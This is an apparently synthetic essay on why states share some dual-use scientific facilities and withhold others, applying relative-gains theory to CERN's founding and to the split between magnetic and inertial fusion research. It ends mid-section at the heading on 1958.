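# Why states share some dual-use scientific infrastructure and hoard others

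## What a state gains and loses by sharing a strategic facility

Dual-use scientific infrastructure is large research equipment, and the programmes around it, with both civilian and military applications. Particle accelerators, fusion experiments, space stations and supercomputers are all dual-use to some degree. Such facilities often cost more than one government wants to spend, so states have a reason to build them together. But the people who build them also learn things that an army could use, which is a reason to keep them at home.

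Since the Second World War, governments have shared some strategic facilities and kept others to themselves. Twelve European states founded a common physics laboratory in 1954, and the United States and Russia began assembling a space station in orbit less than a decade after the Cold War ended. But the nuclear powers have kept the computers they use to simulate their warheads under national control throughout this period.

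The label "dual use" does little to explain why states share some facilities and hoard others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, and that every modern arms control agreement limits some military asset with a civilian use. The explanation therefore has to lie in what a particular facility would give a particular partner, and in how much the sharing state would mind the partner having it.

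### Pooling, exchanging and selling

Pooling means that several states jointly fund, govern and use one facility or programme. Members contribute money or finished components (known as in-kind contributions). They vote on the budget and send their scientists and engineers to work there.

Much scientific cooperation is looser than sharing a facility. States that exchange results publish papers and let their researchers visit one another, but each keeps control of its own machines. A state that sells access lets foreigners buy a rocket launch or computer time, but it still owns the equipment and can cut off a customer overnight. A member of a pooled facility is much harder to remove because it has a vote, usually a treaty, and often its own equipment on site.

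Forms of sharing also differ in how much know-how they expose. Publishing a result reveals only the result. A customer learns what the service can do and perhaps a little about how it works. Partners in a joint project sit in on design reviews, meet the suppliers and hear about failed prototypes, and so can learn much of what they would need to build the next machine. Engineers can reduce this exposure, but rarely eliminate it, by defining a clean interface, a boundary between the partners' hardware across which they share only the information needed to connect the parts. The opposite of pooling is withholding, in which a state keeps the facility or its know-how national through secrecy, export controls or simply by admitting no partners.

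Five cases cover the range. Fusion research takes up two rows because governments treated its two branches differently.

| Case | Purpose | Members | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Particle physics laboratory near Geneva | 12 European states at the founding | 1954 | Shared |
| Fusion, magnetic | Energy from fuel held in magnetic fields | National programmes, later joint machines | Early 1950s, opened in 1958 | Shared |
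| Fusion, inertial | Energy and weapons physics from fuel pellets compressed by lasers | National programmes | 1960s | Largely withheld |
| ITER | Experimental fusion reactor in France | China, EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, United States | Treaty of 2006 | Shared |
| International Space Station | Laboratory in orbit | United States, Russia, Japan, Canada, European states | 1998 | Shared, without China |
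| Classified supercomputing | Weapons simulation and codebreaking | None | 1940s | Withheld |

Some governments and researchers now propose to pool the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main physical input is compute, the computing power used to train and run these models. The product is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

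### The leader's choice

When someone proposes sharing a technology, the decision that matters most is usually that of the state furthest ahead in it. States that are behind have obvious reasons to agree, but the leader has to consider what it would get in return for letting them catch up.

Partners share the cost of a facility, and they may bring skills, materials or customers that the leading state lacks. The United States developed its most advanced combat aircraft, the Joint Strike Fighter (now the F-35), with foreign partners. *Capturing Fortress Europe*, a paper on that decision, traces it to the sharp fall in weapons budgets in the 1990s. American manufacturers needed sales in Western Europe, and collaboration was a way to secure them. In return, foreign industry received a share of the work and some technology. The main drawback of sharing is spillover, which occurs when a partner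 acquires a military or commercial capability by taking part.

In the 1980s and 1990s, political scientists debated a general version of the question of how heavily a leader should weigh the gains and losses from sharing. Neoliberal institutionalists, on one side of the debate, held that states mostly want to do well for themselves and that repeated dealings let them cooperate even with no authority above them to enforce promises. Their standard illustration was the prisoner's dilemma. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller 2024) gives a version in which two players lose 1 each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. If they play once, both defect, because each loses less by defecting whatever the other does. Over three rounds, though, each player loses 15 if both always defect and only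 3 if both always cooperate, so players who expect to meet again have something to gain from restraint.

Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) was the best-known reply from the realist side, the school that starts from the insecurity of states. A state, in Grieco's account, looks at its relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with its partner, as well as at how much it gains in itself. It may turn down a profitable deal because the partner would profit more and could use the difference against it later. Grieco put this into a formula:

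U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the value of the deal to the state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between the two gains. If k is zero, only the state's own gain counts. As k rises, a gap in the partner's favour reduces U more.

Applied to a research facility, the formula gives a simple test. Suppose two states would each build the same facility at a cost of C. If they build one together and split the bill, each saves C/2. The laggard also picks up military know-how worth s. The leader's own gain is then C/2, the laggard's is C/2 + s, and the gap is just s. The deal is worth C/2 − k·s to the leader, so it pools only if

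C/2 > k·s

If a facility costs 10, a leader with k = 0.5, facing a partner it half trusts, tolerates a spillover of up to 10. With k = 2, the limit drops to 2.5. Doubling the cost doubles both limits, to 20 and 5. Expensive machines are therefore easier to share than cheap ones with the same military value, and a project that a leader would reject with one partner may be easy to share with another.

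The weak point is k, which nobody can observe directly. If a state refuses a deal, an analyst can always say afterwards that its k must have been high, and then the formula explains nothing. But Grieco listed circumstances that raise k, and an analyst can check those in advance. *Partners and rivals* (Tucker, 1991) summarizes them. Concern about the gap grows when the partner is a long-term adversary, when the matter is one of security rather than economics, and when the state's own power has been declining. It also grows when gains are easy to turn into new capabilities in the same field or carry over to others. Most of these circumstances depend on the partner and the technology, so k can differ between two projects that the same government is considering in the same year.

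### Where to put the zero

The political scientist Robert Lieshout (1992) pointed out in *Neo-institutional realism* that Grieco compared the two partners' gains with each other but neglected what would happen without a deal. Lieshout observed that a state may hate the thought of its ally gaining far more than it does from an alliance, but will still sign if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

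The objection matters in practice for shared facilities, because the worked example assumes that both states would otherwise build alone, and often they would not. Suppose the facility is worth 8 to each state and costs 10. Neither would build it alone, but together they pay 5 each and come out 3 ahead. That gain is smaller than the saving of 5 in the first version, so a leader with k = 0.5 now tolerates a spillover of only 6. The spillover is also smaller if the laggard would have learned the same things from its own programme three years later, because pooling then gives it only a three-year head start. A leader that counts the full value of the know-how as a loss will turn down deals it should accept.

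Lieshout also objected to the formula itself. Suppose a state expects to gain 25 from a deal and its partner 60. Grieco's verbal rule, that states shun deals from which others gain more, implies that the state will refuse. With k = 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, just above zero, so the state accepts. Lieshout took this as a sign that the equation fails to express what realists believe. It can equally be read as an improvement on the verbal rule. Under the formula, a state accepts as long as its partner's gain is less than (1 + 1/k) times its own, or about 2.4 times when k is 0.7. Governments do join projects from which others gain more, and a rule that sets a limit on the gap fits that behavior better than one that always implies refusal.

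### Paying for the gap

A laggard can offer the leader compensation for access. In the earlier example of a facility that costs 10, with a suspicious leader (k = 2) and a spillover of 5, the leader refuses because sharing is worth 5 − 2 × 5 = −5 to it. If the laggard pays the leader an extra sum t, the leader's gain rises by t and the laggard's falls by t. The gap between them shrinks by 2t, so the deal is worth −5 + 5t to the leader. The leader therefore accepts any payment above 1, and a laggard that pays just over 1 still keeps almost 9 of its total gain of 10.

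Tucker built compensation into a model of firms, or states, that develop advanced technology together while remaining potential competitors. The weaker partner has to accept worse terms or make a side-payment to cover the stronger one's loss of position. The model also implies that the stronger side may do best with a partner well below its own level. Let x be the weaker side's technical level as a fraction of the stronger side's, so that a firm rated 2 on a five-point scale has x = 0.5 beside a firm rated 4. The stronger side's net payoff is κx − αe^x. The first term is the benefit of having a competent partner, and κ sets its size (κ is unrelated to Grieco's k). The second is the loss of position, which grows faster as the partner approaches parity, and α measures how much the stronger side minds that loss. The payoff peaks at x = ln(κ/α). If κ is twice α, the best partner is at about 69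 percent of the stronger side's level. If α then rises by a third, the figure falls to about 41 percent.

A state has more reason to share with a partner that is somewhat weaker, because a much weaker one contributes too little and an equal one poses too great a threat. Tucker compared two Franco-German projects in military aircraft. In the Alpha Jet, a trainer and light attack aircraft, the disparity between the partners was moderate, and the two countries built it. In the European fighter project of the 1980s, the disparity was small, and France left in 1985 to build its own. Both outcomes fit the pattern, but two projects between the same two countries are weak evidence, and France had other reasons to want a national fighter.

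Adding t and s assumes that money and military capability trade against each other at a fixed rate. A finance ministry may accept that assumption, but a general staff that fears a particular weapon probably does not, and no reasonable sum is large enough to offset that fear.

States other than the leader may also refuse to cooperate. *Technology Competition and International Co-operation* (2013) models states that care about their national share of new industries. When some states are much better able than others to capture the new markets, the expected losers stay out and the treaty fails. In another version of the model, one state's self-interested investment in a technology lowers prices for everyone else and makes cooperation easier.

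### When the gap matters

Grieco treated k as always above zero, even among allies. Other critics accepted that states sometimes worry about gaps and asked when.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the worry about relative gains to the constraints that states face, where most earlier work had traced it to their preferences. The states in Powell's game want only to do well for themselves, but one that gets ahead may be able to attack the other. If it would gain more from attacking than it would lose by fighting, neither state can safely let a gap open, and cooperation breaks down. If it would lose more than it gained, the same two states, with the same preferences, ignore the gap and take the deal. Concern about relative gains therefore depends on how viable force is. Miller concludes that the degree of concern needs explaining, and that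 a scholar who simply assumes it has mistaken an effect for a cause.

This also shows why repetition does less to prevent defection than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. A player who defects in round one normally has to fear punishment in round two. But if the gains from round one leave that player so strong that punishment no longer hurts, the threat doesn't deter. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that relative gains block a deal only if the states cannot commit themselves not to exploit an advantage later.

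Fearon added a second condition, which realists had mostly overlooked. The states must also be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative power. If they can, the initial gap is only a starting point for bargaining, and the side-payment above closes it. Grieco thought it implausible that states would routinely bargain such gaps away. Fearon thought a gap could still block a deal if the partners are cautious and unsure how large it will be. Suppose the spillover from the facility costing 10 is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average is 2, which is within the limit of 2.5 for a leader with k = 2. But half the time the leader ends up with 5 − 2 × 4 = −3, and a cautious government may prefer to do nothing. Such uncertainty is normal in research, since nobody knows beforehand what they will learn from a new machine.

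Fearon focused mainly on a different obstacle, bargaining over terms. A laboratory has one site and one director, and each contract goes to some country's industry. The longer the partners expect an arrangement to last, the more each gains by holding out for a better share, so a facility meant to run for decades encourages a long dispute before construction begins. Having several partners weakens this incentive, because the others may go ahead without a state that holds out too long, unless the project depends on that state.

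Duncan Snidal's answer to Grieco also depended on the number of states. Among many states, two that cooperate both pull ahead of those that stayed out, whereas in a world of two states, any ground one loses is to its only competitor. Grieco's formula shows this with a small change, in which the leader compares its gain with the average gain of all other states instead of with its partner's alone. In the example with a cost of 10, k = 2 and a spillover of 5, the leader gains 5 and the partner 10, so in a world of two states the deal is worth −5 to the leader. With six states, four of them outside the deal and gaining nothing, the others' average gain is 2. The deal is then worth 5 − 2 × (2 − 5) = 11, so even the most distrustful state in the example has a reason to sign.

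In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's exchange *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that the impact of relative gains falls as the number of states rises, with or without the disputed assumptions. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but incomplete, since states have other reasons to be sensitive to gaps in gains.

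Snidal's result applies to strategic facilities only to the extent that the leading state worries about all other states about equally. A government with one serious rival still faces the two-state case, however many friendly countries sign the treaty. This suggests that the historical record should show large memberships with little anxiety where the leader's main rival is not involved, and hard bargaining or exclusion where it is.

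### What kind of technology

Scholars of relative gains have written much about states but little about technology. Vaynman and Volpe partly fill this gap, though for a related problem. They ask why states manage to agree on limits for some weapons but fail to do so for others, and they attribute the difference to two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical characteristics, how far military and civilian development diverge, how each side deploys the finished product, and how fast an owner could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When outsiders cannot see the difference, they need more intrusive inspection to detect cheating.

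Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Nuclear technology is important but niche, confined to its own plants and units, while aircraft are used widely in both sectors. Integration matters because inspectors can learn about more than the technology they came to inspect. They may learn about a whole industry from visiting a drone factory, but would learn little about tanks or radar from visiting a reactor.

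Vaynman and Volpe derive four predictions from these properties. Agreement should be easiest when a technology is distinguishable and niche, as with long-range missiles after 1970. When it is indistinguishable but niche, as in the nuclear field, states need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them. When it is distinguishable but widespread, as with warships, they predict that states will rely on their own intelligence or on tightly limited visits. Agreement should be hardest when a technology is both indistinguishable and widespread, as with cyber weapons, because states need inspections that are too risky to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this region the dead zone.

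They tested the predictions on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed character over time. By their own ratings, 23 episodes support the theory strongly, one supports it moderately, and five are neutral. These ratings slightly overstate the support, because the same two scholars rated both the technologies and the outcomes, and one of the 23 strong cases is the absence of any treaty on motor vehicles, which has simpler explanations.

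The histories of individual cases are more persuasive. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space launchers and missiles then used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans insisted on inspecting both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could tell them apart, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the first treaties limiting strategic missiles followed.

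Military and civilian uses of space became harder to tell apart during the 1970s. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had needed no inspections because the Americans were confident they could recognize a bomb in orbit. Over the next decade, satellites took on more military and commercial work, and crewed spacecraft began to dock regularly with space stations. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. Those talks were already stuck when the two governments signed their second strategic missile treaty in June 1979. The same rivals, in the same political climate, could agree on missiles, which were easier to distinguish from civilian technology, but not on anti-satellite weapons, which is good evidence that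 the technology itself mattered.

This evidence is about arms control, however, which differs from building a facility together. An arms inspector wants to know whether the other side is secretly building something. Partners in a joint facility have little trouble finding out what goes on inside it, since they work there, but they worry about how much they teach one another. Distinguishability should therefore matter less for pooling than for arms control. Integration should matter at least as much, because partners work together for years, much longer than inspectors stay.

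Space shows that rival states can share a facility without agreeing to limit related weapons. By Vaynman and Volpe's ratings, space has been in the dead zone since 1970, and no treaty has limited anti-satellite weapons. Yet Americans and Russians built a space station together, using docking spacecraft of the kind that had alarmed both sides. The ratings don't cover computing, because Vaynman and Volpe count only weapons and the platforms that carry them, and leave out components such as microprocessors and support functions such as codebreaking.

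### Secrecy against speed

So far the leader has lost nothing by withholding except its partner's half of the bill. In practice secrecy also slows the state that practises it. Scientists behind a fence cannot consult colleagues outside it, and they repeat mistakes that others have already made. Let p be the extra progress that openness brings to each partner. Since both receive it, the gap between them stays at s, and the test becomes

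C/2 + p > k·s

With a cost of 10, k = 2 and p = 3, the tolerable spillover rises from 2.5 to 4.

The United States, Britain and Canada faced this trade-off after 1945, when they had to decide which of the wartime bomb project's secrets to release. They held six conferences on the subject between November 1947 and the end of 1953. At the second, in September 1948, the participants conceded that a competent enemy could discover any scientific fact on its own, and that continued secrecy would then hamper only those who kept the secret and their friends. The US Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification asked whether "seeking security through secrecy interferes with security by achievement".

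By early 1950, secrecy about low-power research reactors was mainly keeping scientists in friendly countries from working with Americans. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American one. Norway, which owned a heavy-water plant, and the Netherlands, which had hidden ten tons of uranium oxide from the Germans, started up a joint research reactor in July 1951 without American help. Officials had expected that reactor, and in February 1950, partly because of it and a similar one in France, they agreed to declassify low-power research reactors entirely.

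In February 1953 the United States declassified most of the design of the calutron, a machine that separates uranium isotopes with a magnetic field, but kept secret the shape of the metal caps that stopped its high-voltage source from sparking. The principle was in any physics textbook, but the caps had taken years to get right. The physicist Jacob Kistemaker's group in Amsterdam had just designed its own caps. In March Kistemaker visited the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, where the same caps were secret, and checked the Dutch design against an older separator. The British had built that separator independently, so American classification did not cover it.

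## Leaving out the part with military value: CERN

Norway and the Netherlands could share a reactor in 1951 because they only had to trust each other. A laboratory for all of Western Europe was harder to arrange because it needed money from many governments, including West Germany's, and the Allies still forbade the Germans to build reactors. CERN's founders therefore dropped the reactor and kept only the accelerators, which use electric fields to speed up charged particles such as protons and fire them at a target. CERN depended on separability, meaning that partners can build a useful shared facility without the part that has military value.

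### Money and secrecy

Physicists acted first, because the machines they needed had become too expensive for national budgets. An accelerator in California began producing discoveries in 1947, and around 1950 no single European government seemed willing to pay to keep up, as the physicist Kowarski recalled in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961). Several of the physicists had met as expert advisers at the United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy, where they learned to work with diplomats. One of those diplomats, François de Rose of France, took up the idea of a joint European laboratory. He recalls in the CERN Courier that he and the physicist Francis Perrin toured European research centres early in 1950 and found support in Italy, Denmark and Switzerland, but less enthusiasm in other capitals.

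In December 1949 Raoul Dautry, who ran the French atomic energy commission, told a conference in Lausanne that no single country could bring Europe up to American standards in atomic research, according to a press report in Today in Science History's *An Atom Institute Urged for Europe*. Governments were ready to spend on atomic research, Kowarski wrote, but it also made them worry about security and go their own way. The physicists needed a field outside the taboo on uranium fission but near enough for its successes to help the national atomic programmes. They settled on a "close but distinct neighbour", high-energy physics, which studies particles at energies that only large accelerators reach.

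So the founders wanted some spillover, in the form of general benefits, such as trained people, that would reach every member without frightening any of them.

### Germany and the reactor

Some in France promoted a laboratory with a research reactor as well as accelerators. The historian Krige (2005) notes in *CERN's Early History Revisited* that this would necessarily have excluded Germany. A reactor is useful for physics, but it also turns some of its uranium into plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb.

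In June 1950 the American physicist and Nobel laureate Isidor Rabi spoke for the United States at a conference in Florence held by UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. With the State Department's authorization, he secured a resolution supporting regional laboratories in fields where one country's effort was "insufficient for the task". The resolution named no field, but Rabi told the delegates that he had a large instrument in mind, and explained after the session that he meant a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Some delegates guessed that it would cost more than $3 million, according to the press report in Today in Science History's *Prof. Rabi of U. S. at Unesco Parley Asks Setting Up*.

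Many Europeans nevertheless thought Rabi was offering them a reactor as well. His model was Brookhaven, a Long Island laboratory founded by nine universities, which was getting both a reactor and an accelerator. Krige (2004), in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN*, explains that Rabi wanted to copy only Brookhaven's organization, with governments in place of universities. Rabi insisted that a reactor would undermine the collaboration because each government would put its own atomic interests, and its private relationship with Washington, ahead of a common laboratory.

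Belgium had granted the United States and Britain access to uranium from the Belgian Congo under secret wartime contracts. By 1947, after rumours of the deal reached the press, Belgium's prime minister was asking Washington for cooperation on atomic research, as Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto recount in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*. Because Belgium could hope to exchange ore for American reactor knowledge, it had little reason to pool its atomic work with neighbours who had neither ore nor reactor knowledge.

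West Germany was the other obstacle. An Allied law of April 1946 banned German research in eight fields of military significance, including applied nuclear physics and reactor construction, but allowed some peaceful basic science. Accelerators did not automatically count as peaceful, and as late as August 1948 the American military government refused to let scientists in Göttingen have a modest one built. By 1950 Washington wanted a recovered Germany inside European institutions, as a barrier to Communism, and Rabi named it as a possible member. Accelerators were as military as they had been in 1948, but the United States was less worried about Germany as a partner and would now accept an accelerator, though still not a reactor.

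Krige's *Isidor I. Rabi and CERN* (2005) presents German membership as Rabi's main motive for withholding support from the reactor. Kowarski's account gives the Europeans more credit. In it, Rabi and the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi discussed high-energy physics as the obvious candidate on the eve of the Florence speech. Much of this testimony comes from participants who may have remembered the choice as clearer than it was, but they agree on why a reactor was a problem. According to Petitjean's *Cool heads in the cold war* (2006), participants at a meeting in Geneva chose an accelerator over a reactor in December 1950.

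### What the members signed

Eleven governments set up a provisional council in February 1952, and the permanent convention followed on 1 July 1953. Under Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (HMSO, 1960), the organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". Both rules remain in CERN's current version of the convention.

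These promises apply only to the laboratory, so members can do what they like at home. Britain had tested an atomic bomb nine months before the signing, and France tested one in 1960. Neither test broke the convention. Members agreed to help people and scientific information move between them, but Article III lets them withhold anything whose release they consider contrary to their security. The convention provides for no inspectors. Since CERN publishes its results, a member cannot gain a secret lead from them, and since members need not hand over their own secrets, joining exposes little. Outsiders can read the results for free, so members pay for a vote, time on the machines and training for their scientists.

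The drafters also specified CERN's equipment in the treaty. CERN was to build a proton synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator, of more than 10 GeV (billion electronvolts, a measure of particle energy) and a smaller machine of about 0.6 GeV. Anything further, such as a reactor, could not be added through the annual budget. It had to be approved as a supplementary programme by two-thirds of all members, and no state had to fund it.

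### Splitting the bill

In 1952 the planners estimated that the first seven years would cost 120 million Swiss francs, or $27.3 million, about nine times the guess made in Florence. By the spring of 1953 the estimate had risen to 130 million francs. The table shows the first scale of contributions and what each member would have paid if that scale had applied to the whole sum. That scale applied only until the end of 1956. After that, the council set a new one every three years based on national income.

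| Member | Opening share (%) | Share of 130 million francs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 23.84 | 31.0 |
| France | 23.84 | 31.0 |
| West Germany | 17.70 | 23.0 |
| Italy | 10.20 | 13.3 |
| Sweden | 4.98 | 6.5 |
| Belgium | 4.88 | 6.3 |
| Switzerland | 3.71 | 4.8 |
| Netherlands | 3.68 | 4.8 |
| Denmark | 2.48 | 3.2 |
| Yugoslavia | 1.93 | 2.5 |
| Norway | 1.79 | 2.3 |
| Greece | 0.97 | 1.3 |

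Greece paid about 1 percent of the cost for access to a laboratory it could never have built alone. Even Britain and France each paid less than a quarter, and the convention capped any member's required share of the basic programme at 25 percent. Each state had one vote, and a simple majority could adopt the budget, so in theory the seven smallest contributors could outvote the other five while paying less than a fifth of the total. Large states would probably not have accepted that rule for a facility their security depended on.

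The members had equal votes but were not equally able to use the machines. Some had no university group in nuclear physics. From the early 1960s, CERN trained physicists from these countries and lent equipment to their laboratories, as Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025) describes. This gave the poorer members more for their money and brought CERN more users.

Governments committed themselves in steps. The first pledges, from Italy, France and Belgium, came to about $10,000, and the provisional organization expected to need $200,000 to $250,000. Ministers could agree to sums like these without much debate, and by the time they had to consider the full cost, the project had designs, a staff and a site. Kowarski thought this gradual start helped CERN succeed.

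Britain was the slowest to commit because it had the best alternative to a common laboratory and so needed one least. Its physicists considered themselves ahead of the rest of Europe, and one described the plan as among UNESCO's "high-flown and crazy ideas". The British preferred a modest laboratory attached to Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. In October 1952 a minister told Parliament that the government sympathized with the project but had not found it necessary to formally join the planning council (Hansard 1952).

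Britain's reluctance gave it less bargaining power than its size suggests. The convention would take effect once seven states had ratified it, provided that Switzerland, the host, was one of them and that their shares totaled at least 75 percent. The other eleven states had 76.16 percent, so they could have gone ahead without Britain. Fearon expected a holdout to lose its leverage in this situation. Britain ratified in December 1953, and the convention entered into force the following September.

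### What Washington expected to gain

The United States never became a member of CERN. Rabi tried unsuccessfully to get Marshall Plan money for the laboratory. Krige nevertheless finds that American officials had several reasons to want it built.

One reason for the United States to support CERN was the science itself. Alan Waterman, the director of the National Science Foundation, said in 1952 that radar, the atomic bomb, jet aircraft and penicillin all depended on research from abroad. American physicists were also about to have less time for basic research. President Truman had backed the hydrogen bomb early in 1950, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of the profession in weapons research. If Europeans published good unclassified physics, Americans could use the results.

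Americans could also learn what other scientists were capable of. In a State Department report of May 1950, a panel that included Rabi recommended international exchanges partly because they let American scientists discreetly judge the abilities of colleagues in the Soviet Union and elsewhere. Krige infers that CERN could serve this purpose. The report shows that people around Rabi had the idea, but not that anyone in Washington supported CERN because of it.

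Krige's strongest evidence concerns Germany. A common laboratory would let German physics recover while limiting Germans who worked there to non-military research. American officials feared that rebuilding European physics could revive German militarism, and that Communists in the French atomic energy commission would leak secrets to Moscow. The laboratory eased the second worry because it had no secrets to leak.

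Herwig Schopper, a former director general of CERN, thought this gave Rabi too large a part. In *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005), he replied that the Florence declaration essentially summarized two European initiatives. Amaldi, Perrin and other physicists had already proposed a joint research centre, and the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont had brought together politicians who wanted one too. Rabi said that he "bowed out" once the resolution had passed, because the rest was a European affair. Krige answered that he had not been trying to assign credit.

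The Lausanne conference, six months before Florence, is enough to show that Schopper is right about where the idea came from. Krige explains why the United States did not stand in the way. In 1950, "nuclear" still suggested bombs and state secrets, so Europeans had reason to worry that Washington would obstruct them, and they took Rabi's speech as a sign that it would not.

### Brookhaven's advice

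American physicists soon began actively helping CERN. In 1952 CERN was planning a 10 GeV copy of the Cosmotron, Brookhaven's new accelerator, and three of its planners arranged to visit Brookhaven for advice. Courant's first-hand account, *Brookhaven and CERN* (2007), describes how a Brookhaven study group came up with a much better design while considering what to tell them.

The magnets in a ring accelerator bend the beam into a circle and must also keep it from spreading. The Cosmotron's magnets held the beam loosely, so it needed a wide channel with huge magnets around it. Raising the energy tenfold would have taken 100 times as much steel, according to the magazine Symmetry. The Brookhaven group proposed alternating the direction of the magnets, so that the field grew stronger towards the inside of the ring in one magnet and towards the outside in the next. Each magnet squeezes the beam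 in one direction and spreads it in the other, but the net effect of the whole series is to squeeze it. This method, called strong focusing, keeps the beam narrow, so the magnets can be much smaller.

The visitors arrived a week or two later, and their hosts told them everything. They went home and recommended a 30 GeV machine. The finished machine reached 24 GeV, and later 28, for little more than the price of the original plan, according to CERN's *Redesigning the Proton Synchrotron*. Brookhaven built a similar machine, and the two teams raced each other while exchanging internal reports. Two Brookhaven physicists spent six months of 1953 working with the CERN designers. Brookhaven then lost time building a small model to test a step that theorists on both sides expected to be easy. CERN had a beam in November 1959, and Brookhaven followed in 1960.

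The leader had given away its best idea and finished second. It lost some prestige, but the military spillover was negligible, and the leader now had a second expert team working on the same design problems.

### Dubna and the exchanges between blocs

CERN had one Communist founding member, Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow. Accounts differ on how firmly the organizers shut out the rest of Eastern Europe. Kowarski wrote that UNESCO invited its Eastern European members to the conference of December 1951 and heard nothing back, whereas Petitjean writes that they were explicitly excluded from December 1950 on. In 1955 Soviet delegates informally proposed taking part, but CERN had suspended new admissions for at least two years and turned them down.

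That November, Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the Soviet ministry for atomic weapons and energy, proposed a separate institute for the socialist countries. He told the Communist Party's Central Committee that the Americans had orchestrated CERN and would make extensive use of its work. The Americans had not orchestrated CERN, but Krige's research suggests that Vannikov was roughly right about their use of its work. He also doubted that paying for the equipment would guarantee access to it in a crisis.

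Eleven socialist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow, in March 1956. The Soviet government opened what had been a secret, military-controlled site to the new members, along with a 10 GeV accelerator that was then among the most powerful in the world. The government kept its next big accelerator, at Serpukhov, under national control. Like the Western Europeans before it, the Soviet Union was separating the nuclear research it could share from the rest.

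CERN and the institute at Dubna began exchanging staff in 1960, when three Dubna physicists came to CERN for six months. The exchanges grew after the accelerator at Serpukhov reached a record energy of 76 GeV in 1967. CERN agreed to supply equipment for extracting and sorting the beam, in return for taking part in the experiments. Soviet physicists had to come to Geneva to learn how to run the equipment, so the Soviet Union gained know-how as well as hardware.

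Accelerator physics was harmless enough to share, but some of the parts had other uses, so Western export controls applied to the shipments. CERN and Swiss officials sorted the equipment by origin and asked the supplying countries for permission. The European governments agreed, but the United States blocked a laser and some similar items, and Serpukhov had to find replacements.

American exchanges with the Soviet Union developed more slowly, because both governments insisted on strict reciprocity and many American laboratories had classified areas. Hof and colleagues date the first documented long stay to 1970, when six Americans spent six months at Serpukhov. An agreement that November provided for seven scientists to go each way. CERN had made financial concessions in 1967 to gain access to Serpukhov, but by 1974 it was building a larger accelerator that Soviet physicists wanted to use,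 so it asked them for money and equipment.

Some physicists hoped to go further and build a single world accelerator. Forty-five of them, fifteen each from the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe, met near Geneva in 1971 and agreed to set up a joint study group. Three years later the American laboratory director Robert Wilson proposed merging CERN, Serpukhov and his own laboratory under one council. No government took up the proposal. Fear of military spillover is a poor explanation for this, since accelerators had no more military value than in 1953. Both superpowers could still afford their own machines, and each wanted to own the biggest. The Americans turned the idea into a project of their own, the Superconducting Super Collider, and cancelled it in 1993.

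## Opening one branch of a science and keeping the other secret: fusion research

CERN's founders shared accelerators and excluded reactors, a fairly easy line to draw. Fusion was harder to divide because its two main branches, magnetic and inertial confinement, pursue the same reaction in the same fuel. By the end of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were publishing their work on magnetic confinement. Work on inertial confinement stayed largely secret until the 1990s, and parts of it are still secret.

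### Two ways to confine a plasma

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. The easiest fuel to ignite is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, but even that has to reach about 100 million degrees Celsius. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons, and no solid container can hold it. To yield more energy than the heating took, the plasma must stay dense enough for long enough, though a denser plasma can be held for less time.

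In magnetic confinement, magnets hold a plasma less than a hundred-thousandth as dense as air. A power plant would have to keep the heat in for a relatively long time, several seconds. The leading design is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that Soviet physicists developed in the 1950s.

Inertial confinement holds a dense plasma together for a very short time. Lasers or particle beams heat the outside of a fuel pellet a few millimetres across, the outer layers fly off, and the recoil drives the rest inwards. The fuel becomes many times denser than lead and burns in about a ten-billionth of a second, before it can fly apart.

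A hydrogen bomb works on the second principle. A fission explosion gives off X-rays, the casing traps them, and they compress a separate charge of fusion fuel. Laser laboratories use a miniature version of this arrangement, called indirect drive. The beams enter a small metal can, called a hohlraum, through holes and heat its walls, which give off X-rays that crush a fuel capsule inside. In direct drive, the beams hit the capsule itself. The laser fills a building, so nobody could use the apparatus as a bomb, but the experiments measure how materials absorb X-rays, how they behave under extreme pressure and how the layers of an imploding capsule mix. Weapons designers need the same data, and experiments on the thin plasmas used in magnetic fusion provide almost none of it.

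### The opening of 1958

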